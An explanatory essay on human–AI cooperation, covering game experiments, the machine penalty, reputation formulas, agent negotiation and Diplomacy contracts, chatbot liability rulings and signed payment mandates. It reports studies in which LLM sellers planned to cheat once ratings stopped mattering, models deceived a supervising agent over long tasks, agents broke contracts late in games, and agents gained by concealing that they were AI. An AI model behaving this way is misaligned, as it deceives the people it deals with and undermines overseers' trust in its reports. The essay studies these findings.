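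The results on promises need even more careful interpretation. Anwar and Georgalos report that when players said they would cooperate if their partner did, they cooperated in 94% to 98% of cases. Players who threatened to punish a defection did so in only half of the 108 cases in which the partner defected. They conclude that participants keep promises and mostly bluff when they threaten.

However, these counts combine people's statements with GPT-5.2's, and GPT-5.2 made most of them. When people could chat with the AI every round, they made a threat in 1.6% of 849 chats, or about 14 times, so more than 90 of the 108 threats must have come from GPT-5.2. It also made most of the 864 conditional promises, since people made at most about 33. The figures are therefore better evidence about GPT-5.2 than about people. GPT-5.2 kept its promises to cooperate, but it often didn't punish a defection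 after saying it would. It may have relented because the other player apologized in the next chat. This gap between what it said and what it did favors the person, although someone who notices it could start to take advantage.

People kept their agreements less reliably than the agents did. When cooperation broke down in games with chat every round, the person had defected first 95% of the time. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) also cites older work in which people broke promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person.

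### The machine penalty

Many other experiments have found that people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine, an effect called the machine penalty. A review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), calls this finding recurrent but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 3,552 participants. Most of them played five games once each, without talking. In some cases ChatGPT chose for the other player, who still received the money. Participants gave one answer in case the other player decided and another in case ChatGPT did. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) also used silent, one-time games, but each participant faced only one kind of partner.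 The table gives the share of people who made the cooperative choice. The figures for Dvorak and colleagues come from their 2024 preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*.

| Choice | Dvorak: person | Dvorak: ChatGPT | Karpus: person | Karpus: AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 57% | 49% | 49% | 36% |
| Hunt stag in the Stag Hunt | 77% | 70% | 86% | 80% |
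| Trust a partner with money | 73% | 62% | 74% | 78% |
| Repay a partner who trusted you | – | – | 75% | 34% |
| Swerve in Chicken | – | – | 69% | 56% |
| Pick the most popular option in a matching game | 69% | 60% | – | – |

Karpus and colleagues found that people predicted an AI would cooperate about as often as a person would, although the team had expected people to doubt machines. Among those who expected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with the AI. In another game, people who took advantage of a kind partner felt less guilt if the partner was an AI. Karpus and colleagues call this algorithm exploitation, meaning that people take advantage of a machine they expect to be kind.

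Exploitation can't be the whole explanation. In the matching game, both players want to pick the same thing, so nobody gains by letting the partner down, yet people did worse with ChatGPT. People who found the AI's decisions hard to predict also showed a larger drop across the games. The Stag Hunt results suggest another cause too. Karpus and colleagues found no significant penalty there and took this as support for exploitation, but their six-point drop was almost as large as the seven-point drop in the bigger experiment, and with about 100 people per group they couldn't distinguish it from chance. The penalty probably has at least two causes: people feel less obligation to a machine, and they are less sure what it will do. A message about the agent's plan directly addresses that uncertainty.

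The penalty isn't the same everywhere, either. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that algorithm exploitation does not hold across cultures.

### Repetition, talk or a nicer machine

Unlike the experiments with a penalty, Anwar and Georgalos's study had repeated games, conversation and a highly cooperative model. Any of these might explain the difference in results.

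Repetition alone doesn't remove the penalty for being seen as a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 silent rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or a bot. They told about half of each group the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite. The bot was S++, which is S# without the messages. It drew slightly more cooperation than people did (46% compared with 41%), but believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten points, and that gap didn't close over the rounds. The penalty can also make the bot a worse partner, because S++ learned to expect less from people who knew it was a bot and so became less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

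*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller experiment, in which 30 people played 50 rounds under each of three labels for their partner: person, rule-based program and LLM. The partner was always GPT-4 Turbo, but the label changed how much people cooperated.

Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025), cited by Anwar and Georgalos, found that communication increased people's cooperation with LLMs even in games played only once. This fits Farrell and Rabin's point that people often want to cooperate if the other side will. The increase doesn't mean that people cooperated with LLMs as much as they do with each other.

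A machine's cooperation isn't enough to make people cooperate either. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in nearly every silent game, but people still cooperated only half the time. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* tested LLM agents that could talk with people in economic games. People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as people cooperate with each other, but less with the selfish and altruistic ones. GPT-5.2 was fair in roughly this sense, because it started by cooperating and usually answered defection with defection. A designer who makes an agent give in every time will likely get less cooperation than one who makes it fair.

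On this evidence, the best explanation for the missing penalty is conversation combined with a partner that doesn't let itself be exploited. This isn't proven. Anwar and Georgalos had no pairs of people playing in silence, so we can't tell whether there would have been a penalty without chat. In the silent version of the Dvorak and Fehrler experiment, people cooperated with each other only 26% of the time, compared with 49% with GPT-5.2. But random errors in that experiment made cooperation riskier, raising the threshold calculated above from 27% to 40%, so the comparison can't settle the question. That would take a single experiment with both human and AI partners, each with and without chat.

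A designer also cannot assume that another model will behave like GPT-5.2. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between providers and between generations of models. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma but poorly in games where the players have to coordinate, such as when two friends want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

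The same model can cooperate more or less depending on how many past rounds it sees. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout played one game without written reasoning and cooperated 0.2% of the time when it saw one past round, 99.3% when it saw three and never when it saw five. In a different game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round whether its prompt included no past rounds or 80. An operator who shortens an agent's memory to save money could unintentionally change how the agent treats people.

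### Does it matter what the agent says?

A conversation also gives people a few minutes to think about the game and a sense that someone is there. Comparing chat with silence can't separate these effects from the effect of the words. Messages may need very little content to help, since chats between people in the Anwar and Georgalos experiment had a median length of two words. But the presence of a message alone doesn't easily explain why messages helped the Manchester students so much less in Aumann's version of the Stag Hunt.

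Lorè and colleagues tested this directly, but only on LLM agents. They took games that pairs of small models had already played, replaced the partner's latest message with irrelevant text, and recalculated how likely the model was to choose each option. They used these probabilities to compute how often the model would be expected to switch options from one round to the next. For example, a model with a 90% chance of cooperating in each round would switch 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The table gives the reduction in expected switching compared with no message, in percentage points. A negative number means that the text increased expected switching.

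| Model | Partner's real message | Irrelevant text | Irrelevant text labeled as the partner's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.9 | 7.4 | −8.2 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −0.8 | 2.4 | −10.9 |

For Qwen, irrelevant text had more than half the effect of a real message, so part of the benefit did not depend on what the partner said. But when the same text appeared as the partner's message, it made Qwen less steady, so content mattered there. For Falcon, irrelevant text worked as well as a real message. The latest message had almost no effect on Granite, although being able to exchange messages throughout a game made it far steadier. That benefit must have come from earlier messages, its own messages or how the game had gone.

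In a second test, a selfish-sounding message made Gemma switch more than a cooperative-sounding one did when the partner had just chosen the option that was best for both, but less when the partner had just chosen the other option.

The agent-only results don't show how people react to irrelevant chat, because an LLM's response to stray words in its prompt isn't a model of human guilt or trust. A designer can use them to predict how the agent will behave when paired with a person, though perhaps not for a model like GPT-5.2, which opened in much the same way with or without chat. The results also suggest an experiment with people, in which one group would discuss the plan with the agent, another would chat with it for just as long about something unrelated, and researchers would compare how much each group cooperates.

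### Saying that it is a machine

Several experiments suggest that an agent gains by hiding what it is. Cooperation with S++ was about ten points lower when people were told it was a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to reverse this by telling another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human, but it made no difference. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI created more closeness in conversation than human partners did, but only when it was labelled as human.

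An agent can also avoid saying whether it is an AI, without posing as a person. In an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, participants who didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT had made the other player's decision behaved about as well as they did toward a known person. They did so even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. People did in fact delegate 42% of their decisions to ChatGPT when the other player wouldn't know, compared with 38% when the other player would.

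Hiding that an agent is an AI seems to increase cooperation less once the agent can talk. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, the main results were the same when the researchers withheld the label. Everyone who played GPT-5.2 knew it was an AI, and cooperation still reached 85%, which leaves little room for concealment to raise it. One conversation raised cooperation by 35 points and concealment raised it by ten, but these figures come from different experiments and aren't directly comparable. Even so, a designer who wants more cooperation should try conversation first.

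Concealing that an agent is a machine also causes problems that don't show up in a single session. Karpus and colleagues warn that people who can't tell whether they are dealing with a machine may begin to exploit other people as well. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that an agent can't ask someone for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy of letting machines deceive them.

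An agent that discloses it is an AI may help cooperation by saying more than that. Mentioning the person behind it probably won't be enough, since players paired with ChatGPT knew that another participant would bear the loss and still cooperated less. Anwar and Georgalos think the AI in their experiment succeeded because it announced a simple rule and then followed it. A supplier's agent could write, "I'm an AI working for the supplier. I'll send you our stock figures every morning as long as you send me yours." No experiment has yet tested such a rule separately from the rest of the conversation.

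## Estimating whom to trust

Suppose a supplier's agent tells a customer that it will send stock figures every morning. The customer must decide how much to rely on that message, and the agent how much to rely on the customer's reply. Each can check the other's record. A trust model turns such a record into an estimate, usually of the probability that the partner will keep its word next time. How high the estimate must be depends on what there is to gain or lose. In the Stag Hunt as Dafoe and colleagues set it up, relying on a partner is the better choice if the estimate is at least 55%. In Aumann's version, the estimate must be at least 7/8, or about 88%.

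### Counting kept and broken promises

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a trust model for online markets, where legal action often costs more than the goods. If a partner has kept *r* promises and broken *s*:

trust = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The formula adds one kept promise and one broken promise to a partner's record, then takes the share kept. A partner who has kept 8 promises and broken 2 therefore gets 9/12, or 0.75, rather than 0.8. A stranger starts at 0.5, and one kept promise raises trust to 2/3 rather than 1. This method assumes that every possible rate of promise-keeping is equally likely before there is any evidence. The record then makes some rates more likely than others, which produces a beta distribution, and the formula gives its average.

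The distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is. A partner with 80 kept promises and 20 broken ones scores 0.79, only slightly above 0.75, but the standard deviation, which measures the likely error, falls from 0.12 to 0.04.

Someone who has no history with a partner can use other people's reports. Jøsang and Ismail add those reports to the counts after discounting each one by the reporter's own record. Suppose a reviewer tells you that a supplier kept 8 promises and broke 2, and that three of the reviewer's six earlier reports turned out well and the rest badly. The discounted report counts as only about 0.7 kept promises and 0.2 broken ones, so your trust in the supplier is 0.59. A report from a stranger would leave it at 0.5.

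### What forgetting does

ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the basic rule assumes a partner's chance of keeping its word never changes. An AI agent's chance can change suddenly if its operator replaces the model. To allow for changes in behaviour, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding new evidence.

Suppose the partner with 8 kept promises and 2 broken ones breaks two more. Without forgetting, the counts are 8 and 4, and trust falls to 9/14, or 0.64. If you first halve the old counts to 4 and 1, the two new broken promises bring them to 4 and 3, and trust falls to 5/9, or 0.56.

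Forgetting also limits how high trust can go. If you multiply the old counts by 0.9 before adding each new promise, they never total more than 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so trust stays below 11/12. With a factor of 0.5, the total stays below 2 and trust below 3/4, so even a partner that keeps every promise could never earn enough trust for Aumann's Stag Hunt.

### The patient deceiver

A partner can exploit the rule by keeping many low-stakes promises and then breaking a high-stakes one. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and rating each other favorably. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious at the last moment.

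Suppose a seller delivers 20 orders worth $10 each and then receives an order for $1,000. The basic rule puts trust in the seller at 21/22, or 95%. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from more valuable transactions. If a $1,000 order counts as one promise, the 20 small orders together count as 0.2, and trust is only 1.2/2.2, or 55%. The seller now has to deliver some large orders to look reliable on them. This makes it more expensive to build trust and then cheat on a large order, but doesn't rule it out, because a seller about to leave the market no longer needs a good reputation.

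Forgetting makes trust fall further after a breach, but it also lets the deceiver recover. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a breach after a long clean record lowers trust from 0.92 to 0.83, and ten more kept promises bring it back up to 0.89. Without forgetting, a breach after 100 kept promises would lower trust only from 0.99 to 0.98.

A deceiver can also start again under a new name, and gains by doing so if their trust has fallen below the 0.5 that strangers get. Jøsang and Ismail assume that nobody can change identity, which is hard to guarantee for AI agents because an operator can create a new identity in minutes.

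LLM agents can arrive at such strategies without instructions. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated online market in which reputation was the only safeguard. It reports that all of the LLM sellers planned to cheat at the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and that 43% showed signs of planning to exploit the opening rounds, before feedback had built up. These figures describe what the sellers planned, but their actions were consistent with those plans.

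Short tests can miss agents that deceive only over longer periods. In *LH-Deception* (2025), some models that looked honest in short tests deceived a supervising agent over a long series of connected tasks. The supervisor's trust fell even when the work still looked good. A record that covered only the finished work, and not whether the agent described it truthfully, would have missed the problem.

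### Believing what people say they will do

An agent that talks with people can keep counts like these for each person. LLMs that only read the conversation tend to give too much weight to the latest promise.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, used games in which 42 university students in China played six rounds of a game resembling a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of five GPT-4o agents. The students could chat with the agent before each choice. Eight open-weight LLMs then predicted the students' choices. When students said what they would do, they announced cooperation 96% of the time, but they defected after 28% of those announcements. The table shows how often the predictions were right in rounds where the student had stated a choice.

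| Rounds | Model saw earlier choices in the game | Model also saw the current chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student kept their word (470) | 76% | 95% |
| Student broke their word (176) | 65% | 17% |
| All rounds with a statement (646) | 73% | 74% |

The chat made little difference to overall accuracy, but it moved the errors to the rounds where students broke their word. Those are the expensive errors for a sales agent deciding whether to grant a discount in return for a promise.

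Ignoring the chat also led to errors when a student announced a choice they had not yet made in that game. From the earlier choices alone, the models estimated a 13% chance that the student would follow through. With the chat, they estimated 69%. The students followed through 40% of the time.

Listing each earlier statement next to the choice that followed it improved the models' estimates. Their average estimate fell from 69% to 40%, matching what the students did. The list also helped when a student had acted against a statement earlier in the game. These students went on to cooperate 29% of the time. The models predicted 49% when given the earlier chats and choices separately, and 40% when given the list. They already had most of the information without the list, but had not connected the statements with the choices.

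These results come from small samples. The 40% figure, for example, covers only 53 rounds, so the true rate could plausibly be from 25% to 58%. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the models' written reasoning, and a model that reasons first might connect statements and choices without help.

A person's record with one agent may not carry over to another. The same students followed through on 82% of their statements to an agent instructed to be agreeable, and 68% to one instructed to be extraverted. A company that runs several agents should therefore be careful about using a single trust score for each customer across all of them.

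People make a similar mistake about each other. According to Zhang and colleagues, Chen and Houser found in 2017 that human observers could tell promises from empty talk, but overestimated how often people kept their promises and couldn't reliably tell which ones would be kept.

### One liar among four scouts

Agents also rely on what others tell them about the world. A false report doesn't break a promise, but it may contradict other reports.

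Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether its Claude models notice this. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scouts. Each scout saw part of the situation, with some overlap between them. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody had told the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The researchers compared the agent with two simple rules, one that averaged all the reports and one that dropped a scout as soon as its reports were found to contradict those of two others.

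Newer models generally did better. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

In another test, trusting the majority led to the wrong answer. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, and only one agent knew each fact that favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. Agents either kept facts to themselves or didn't press them once the group seemed to agree.

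Anthropic concludes that no single level of skepticism would fix both problems. An agent that is quicker to dismiss a lone dissenter will catch more lying scouts but also dismiss the colleague who knows something the others don't. One way to tell the liar from the informed colleague is to ask who else could have seen the same thing. For example, if two other scouts watched the same road and disagree with the first, the first scout's report is probably false. But if only one person interviewed the candidate, the others' silence about the interview isn't evidence against that person.

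### Spotting a saboteur without acting on it

An accurate trust estimate is useful only if the agent acts on it. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested this with groups of five LLM agents that negotiated 20 times in a row over projects such as a permit for delivery hubs. A deal had to settle five issues and needed four of the five votes. One agent was secretly a saboteur that wanted every negotiation to fail. The other four could always have found a deal that met all of their minimum demands. The only thing an agent could carry from one game to the next was a trust score for each of the others, which it updated in one of three ways:

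- With the beta rule, the LLM counted good and bad behavior, such as a kept commitment or an unexplained reversal, and software computed the score with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
- With a rubric, the LLM rated each partner on five measures, including how often its vote had helped sink a deal that failed by a single vote and how often its votes contradicted its stated reasons.
- With free-form scoring, the LLM chose its own criteria, mostly consistency and willingness to compromise.

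In the main set of games, agents had usually identified the saboteur by the fifth game, giving it their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. Over all 20 games, free-form scoring worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and worst for Grok 4.1 Fast, while the rubric worked best for Grok and worst for Gemini. The beta rule came second for both, with a detection rate of about 90% to 95%. Its detection rate also stayed high when recalculated with other forgetting factors. Averaged over all six models, it was 91.0% with a factor of 0.9, 89.8% without forgetting and 86.5% with a factor of 0.5.

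The scores could mislead. Under the beta rule, the saboteur stayed near 0.5, the score of a stranger, because the agents recorded little evidence against it. It stood out only because the honest agents rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. With free-form scoring, some Grok agents told to bargain hard gave the saboteur an average of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from more flexible agents. The hard bargainers may have mistaken the predictability of its constant rejections for reliability.

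Knowing who the saboteur was did not by itself lead to more deals. The table shows Grok's results in groups with one hard bargainer and three flexible agents. The ranges cover the three scoring methods.

| What the agents received | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
| --- | --- |
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores only | 35.5% to 45.0% |
| Instructions for using scores, but every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
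| Instructions and random scores | 55.5% |
| Instructions and real scores | 58.0% to 68.5% |

Agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points with both real scores and instructions, but neither alone produced a clear improvement.

Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its trust scores, given the best possible instructions, and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every possible instruction, but if an instruction raises agreement, the gap must be at least as large as the increase. The researchers took the scores that agents had formed without instructions and gave them to agents with instructions. With beta scores, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, so the gap was at least 30.5 points. Agents without any scores had reached 45.5%, so part of that rise only reversed the drop that came from adding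 scores without instructions.

The voting rule explains much of the waste. A deal could pass with one vote against it, and the saboteur would almost certainly cast that vote. If an honest agent also voted no, hoping for a better offer, the deal failed. This happened in about 90% of the failed negotiations between Gemini agents with trust scores in the main set of games, and in up to 48% of Grok's. The agent that held out had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognized that this made its own vote decisive in only 0.8% of cases. With instructions, Grok's hard bargainers more often reasoned that the saboteur would keep blocking and accepted a decent offer.

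The 23-point gain is a best case. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok did, but it gained at most 16 points and showed no clear gain in the main set of games. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a reasoning version of GPT-5.4 Mini reached deals in more than 94% of games without any scores, so they had little room to improve. The games also included only one saboteur and no human players.

### When people trust an agent more than its work deserves

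People can come to trust an agent because it talks to them, whether or not it works well. In *Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023), 60 people played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and fill orders against the clock, with a simple program as the other cook. Half of the players could see what the program intended to do next. After 50 short games, these players trusted it more, but their teams did not score higher. The display also raised the program's perceived contribution more than its real one.

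Players with the display scored about the same as those without it, but with fewer key presses. A follow-up, however, shows how extra trust can do harm. In *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation*, Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari let 68 players hand ingredients to the program. Players who could see its intentions handed over more and trusted it more, but their teams scored significantly worse. The researchers think the program cooked badly, so the more work people gave it, the worse the team did.

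Suppose you complete 85% of tasks correctly and an agent completes 70%. If you give the agent 30% of the work, 80.5% of all tasks are done correctly. If its clear messages lead you to give it 60%, the figure falls to 76%. With an agent that gets 95% right, the same change would raise the figure from 88% to 91%. Whether the extra trust helps depends on how accurate the agent is, and a message about what it plans to do next is little evidence of its accuracy.

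Extra trust can also make the harm it causes harder to notice, because people who trust an agent may check it less. If an agent fails at 30% of its tasks and you check 10 of its next 20, you will find three failures on average. If you check only two, you will probably find at most one.

Stated intentions had a more useful effect in Berberian and colleagues' third experiment, which had 100 players. Players who saw them felt more in control when a game went well and less in control when the teamwork was clumsy, so their sense of control more closely matched how the game went.

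Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the partner delivers. People can check an agent's expressions of confidence in the same way, by keeping a separate count for each phrase. Suppose an agent has written "I'll almost certainly finish by Friday" 20 times and finished on time in 14 of them. The beta rule gives 15/22, so "almost certainly" from this agent means about 68%. If "I'll probably finish by Friday" came true 13 times out of 20, it means about 64%, and readers learn almost nothing from which phrase the agent uses. The agent could instead report its record by writing "I've met 14 of my last 20 Friday deadlines."

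## Making an agent's promise binding

A commitment device can make an agent more reliable by preventing or penalizing broken promises, whereas a trust estimate only helps a person decide whether to rely on the agent. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as commitment devices. None of these helps if the agent has no means of keeping its promise.

### How large a penalty has to be

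In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, defecting always gains you 0.5 (1.5 instead of 1, or 0 instead of −0.5). Now suppose you have promised to cooperate and must pay a fine of 0.6 if you defect.

| Your choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the promise | 1 | −0.5 |
| Break it and pay the fine | 0.9 | −0.6 |

Keeping the promise is now better in both columns, and any fine above 0.5 has the same effect. The fine must be larger if you might escape it. It must be above 1 if you would pay it only half the time, and above 5 if you would pay it only one time in ten.

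A fine large enough to deter you may be too small to compensate your partner. If you defect against a cooperator, your partner gets −0.5 instead of 1. Receiving your fine of 0.6 would bring them up to only 0.1, and full compensation would take 1.5. The difference matters when an agent breaks a promise by mistake, because a fine doesn't deter mistakes directly.

A reputation works like a fine if breaking a promise costs more than 0.5 in lost business. It doesn't deter a deceiver who is making one last deal before leaving the market. An AI agent has no money of its own, so its operator has to pay any fine. That gives the operator a reason to build an agent that keeps its promises.

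### "I will if you will"

If only you promise to cooperate, the fine applies only to you. Your partner still does best by defecting, which leaves you with −0.5, so you have no reason to promise. A conditional commitment removes this risk. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may be willing to make space, but only if the first driver commits to moving on rather than staying in the lane.

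Suppose you bind yourself to do whatever your partner does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Your partner then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so they cooperate without the threat of a fine.

If you and your partner both say "I will if you will", you could both cooperate or both defect without breaking your word. A contract executed by software can settle this. If you both sign, the software makes the cooperative choice for both of you, and otherwise each of you stays free to choose. Signing gets you a payoff of 1 instead of 0 if your partner also signs, and you get 0 either way if your partner doesn't, so you never lose by signing.

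For a conditional commitment to work, your partner must be able to verify that it is in force and that you can't withdraw it. Whatever carries out your side must also observe your partner's action, or hold their binding signature, before it acts. It can make some mistakes. If it misreads your partner's action with probability *e*, your partner's expected payoff is 1 − 1.5*e* from cooperating and 1.5*e* from defecting, so cooperating is better as long as *e* is below 1/3.

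Both sides also have to agree on what counts as cooperating. "I'll send you our stock figures every morning as long as you send me yours" is fairly easy to check, since software can detect whether a file has arrived, though not whether its figures are right. Software can't check a promise like "I'll be flexible if you're reasonable" because neither "flexible" nor "reasonable" is defined.

### Contracts between Diplomacy agents

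Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, tested binding and non-binding agreements. They gave agents that played without messages a way to sign contracts about the next turn. The agents did not use natural language. A contract specified which moves each side could make, so a program could tell immediately whether either side had broken it.

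In one version, two agents could sign only a peace contract, under which neither would attack the other or help anyone else attack the other. In the other version, an agent could propose complete orders for both sides, and the contract took effect only if both agents chose it. The agents decided what to sign by simulating the next turn under different contracts.

Agents that could sign binding contracts won more often than agents that couldn't. They won up to 56% more often with peace contracts, and up to 2.49 times as often with contracts that specified complete orders. Both groups otherwise chose their moves in the same way, so the contracts explain the difference.

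The researchers then let agents break contracts.

| Agent | What it does after signing | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional Deviator | Picks its best move on the assumption that its partner will keep the contract | Won two to three times as often as agents that always kept contracts |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps contracts, but ignores anyone who has broken one for the rest of the game | Greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage or reversed it |
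| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps contracts, but tries to make anyone who has broken one lose | Won more often than Conditional Deviators when Sanctioning Agents were the majority |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps contracts until breaking one pays well and the others are too weak to retaliate | Won 1.0% to 1.7% more often than Sanctioning Agents |

After a breach, a Sanctioning Agent scores each move by subtracting the deviator's chance of winning from its own. Suppose one move would leave the agent with a 20% chance and the deviator with 25%, and another would leave the agent with 17% and the deviator with 15%. The scores are −5 and +2, so the agent picks the second, giving up three percentage points of its own chance to lower the deviator's by ten.

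The Learned Deviator shows how well this threat works. The researchers tuned it to win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents, and the best version kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts. It still won 1.7% more often, but that advantage is tiny. If every game had one winner, it would mean winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%.

The agent broke few contracts, but it broke peace contracts late in the game, on turn 82 on average in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it broke one, though the breach wasn't the only reason, because it picked moments when the other players were already weak. A partner who looked only at the share of contracts kept would have badly underestimated the risk late in the game.

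Punishing also harms the punisher, as the example above shows. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is not completely stable, because agents that keep learning may stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. They suggest reputation systems and courts as other ways to deter breaches.

### When a company answers for its agent's words

When an agent misleads a customer, a court can't fine the agent, so it has to decide whether the company behind it should pay. One of the first well-known decisions is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. It linked to a page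 with the real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. The tribunal awarded the difference, C$650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

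Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless and that reasonable reliance on its chatbot had caused a loss. The decision does not establish that a chatbot's promise is a contract, which a customer could normally enforce without proving carelessness.

In December 2025, China's Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on a more explicit promise. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (CTILS, 2026) reports that a general-purpose chatbot gave a user false information about a university campus, insisted it was right, and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the provider for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI cannot make a legally binding declaration itself, and that nothing showed the company had used the chatbot to express an intention to pay. It also found that the user could not reasonably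 rely on the promise. The company had displayed clear warnings and taken the usual steps to improve accuracy, and the user had suffered no actual harm.

These cases differ in their facts as well as their legal systems. Air Canada's chatbot answered a question about the airline's own fares, while the Chinese one offered money that its provider had given users no reason to expect. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that a company's choices affect how far people can reasonably rely on its chatbot. People have less reason to rely on a chatbot that gives office hours on a public page than on one that addresses customers by name inside their accounts. The article adds that a chatbot without authority to change a contract can still mislead a customer.

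According to the Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026), English courts are likely to reason much as the Canadian tribunal did, although its decision doesn't bind them, and it is still unsettled which warnings will protect a company.

California's Civil Code section 1714.46 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. The section doesn't turn an agent's promise into a contract.

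The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) is a template from the United Nations' trade law commission that countries can enact. Under it, a contract can be valid even if no person reviewed what the automated system did. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the system's actions count as those of whoever uses it for contracting, even if the outcome was unexpected. There is an exception if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

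Suppose a hotel's agent mistakenly offers a $200 room for $170. A guest has no reason to suspect an error, so the hotel can't back out just because the price was a mistake. If the agent offers the room for $2, the guest should realize that the price is wrong and probably can't hold the hotel to it. Someone who tricks an agent into making an absurd promise usually couldn't enforce it either, for the same reason.

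### Signed mandates

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know that the agent's user authorized the purchase, because the user might later deny it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized. One mandate covers what the agent may buy and another covers the payment. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body.

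If the user is present, they approve the final cart directly. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also allows purchases while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates that set limits, such as which shops it may use, which items it may buy and how much it may spend.
2. An interface that runs without an LLM shows the limits to the user. Once the user approves, it creates the signed mandates, which also name the agent's digital key so that no one else can use them.
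3. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the shop signs the exact cart. The agent then signs "closed" mandates that apply only to that cart.
4. The shop checks that the cart is within the limits, and the payment companies check the payment. They must use ordinary deterministic code for this, not an LLM.
5. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what each party saw.

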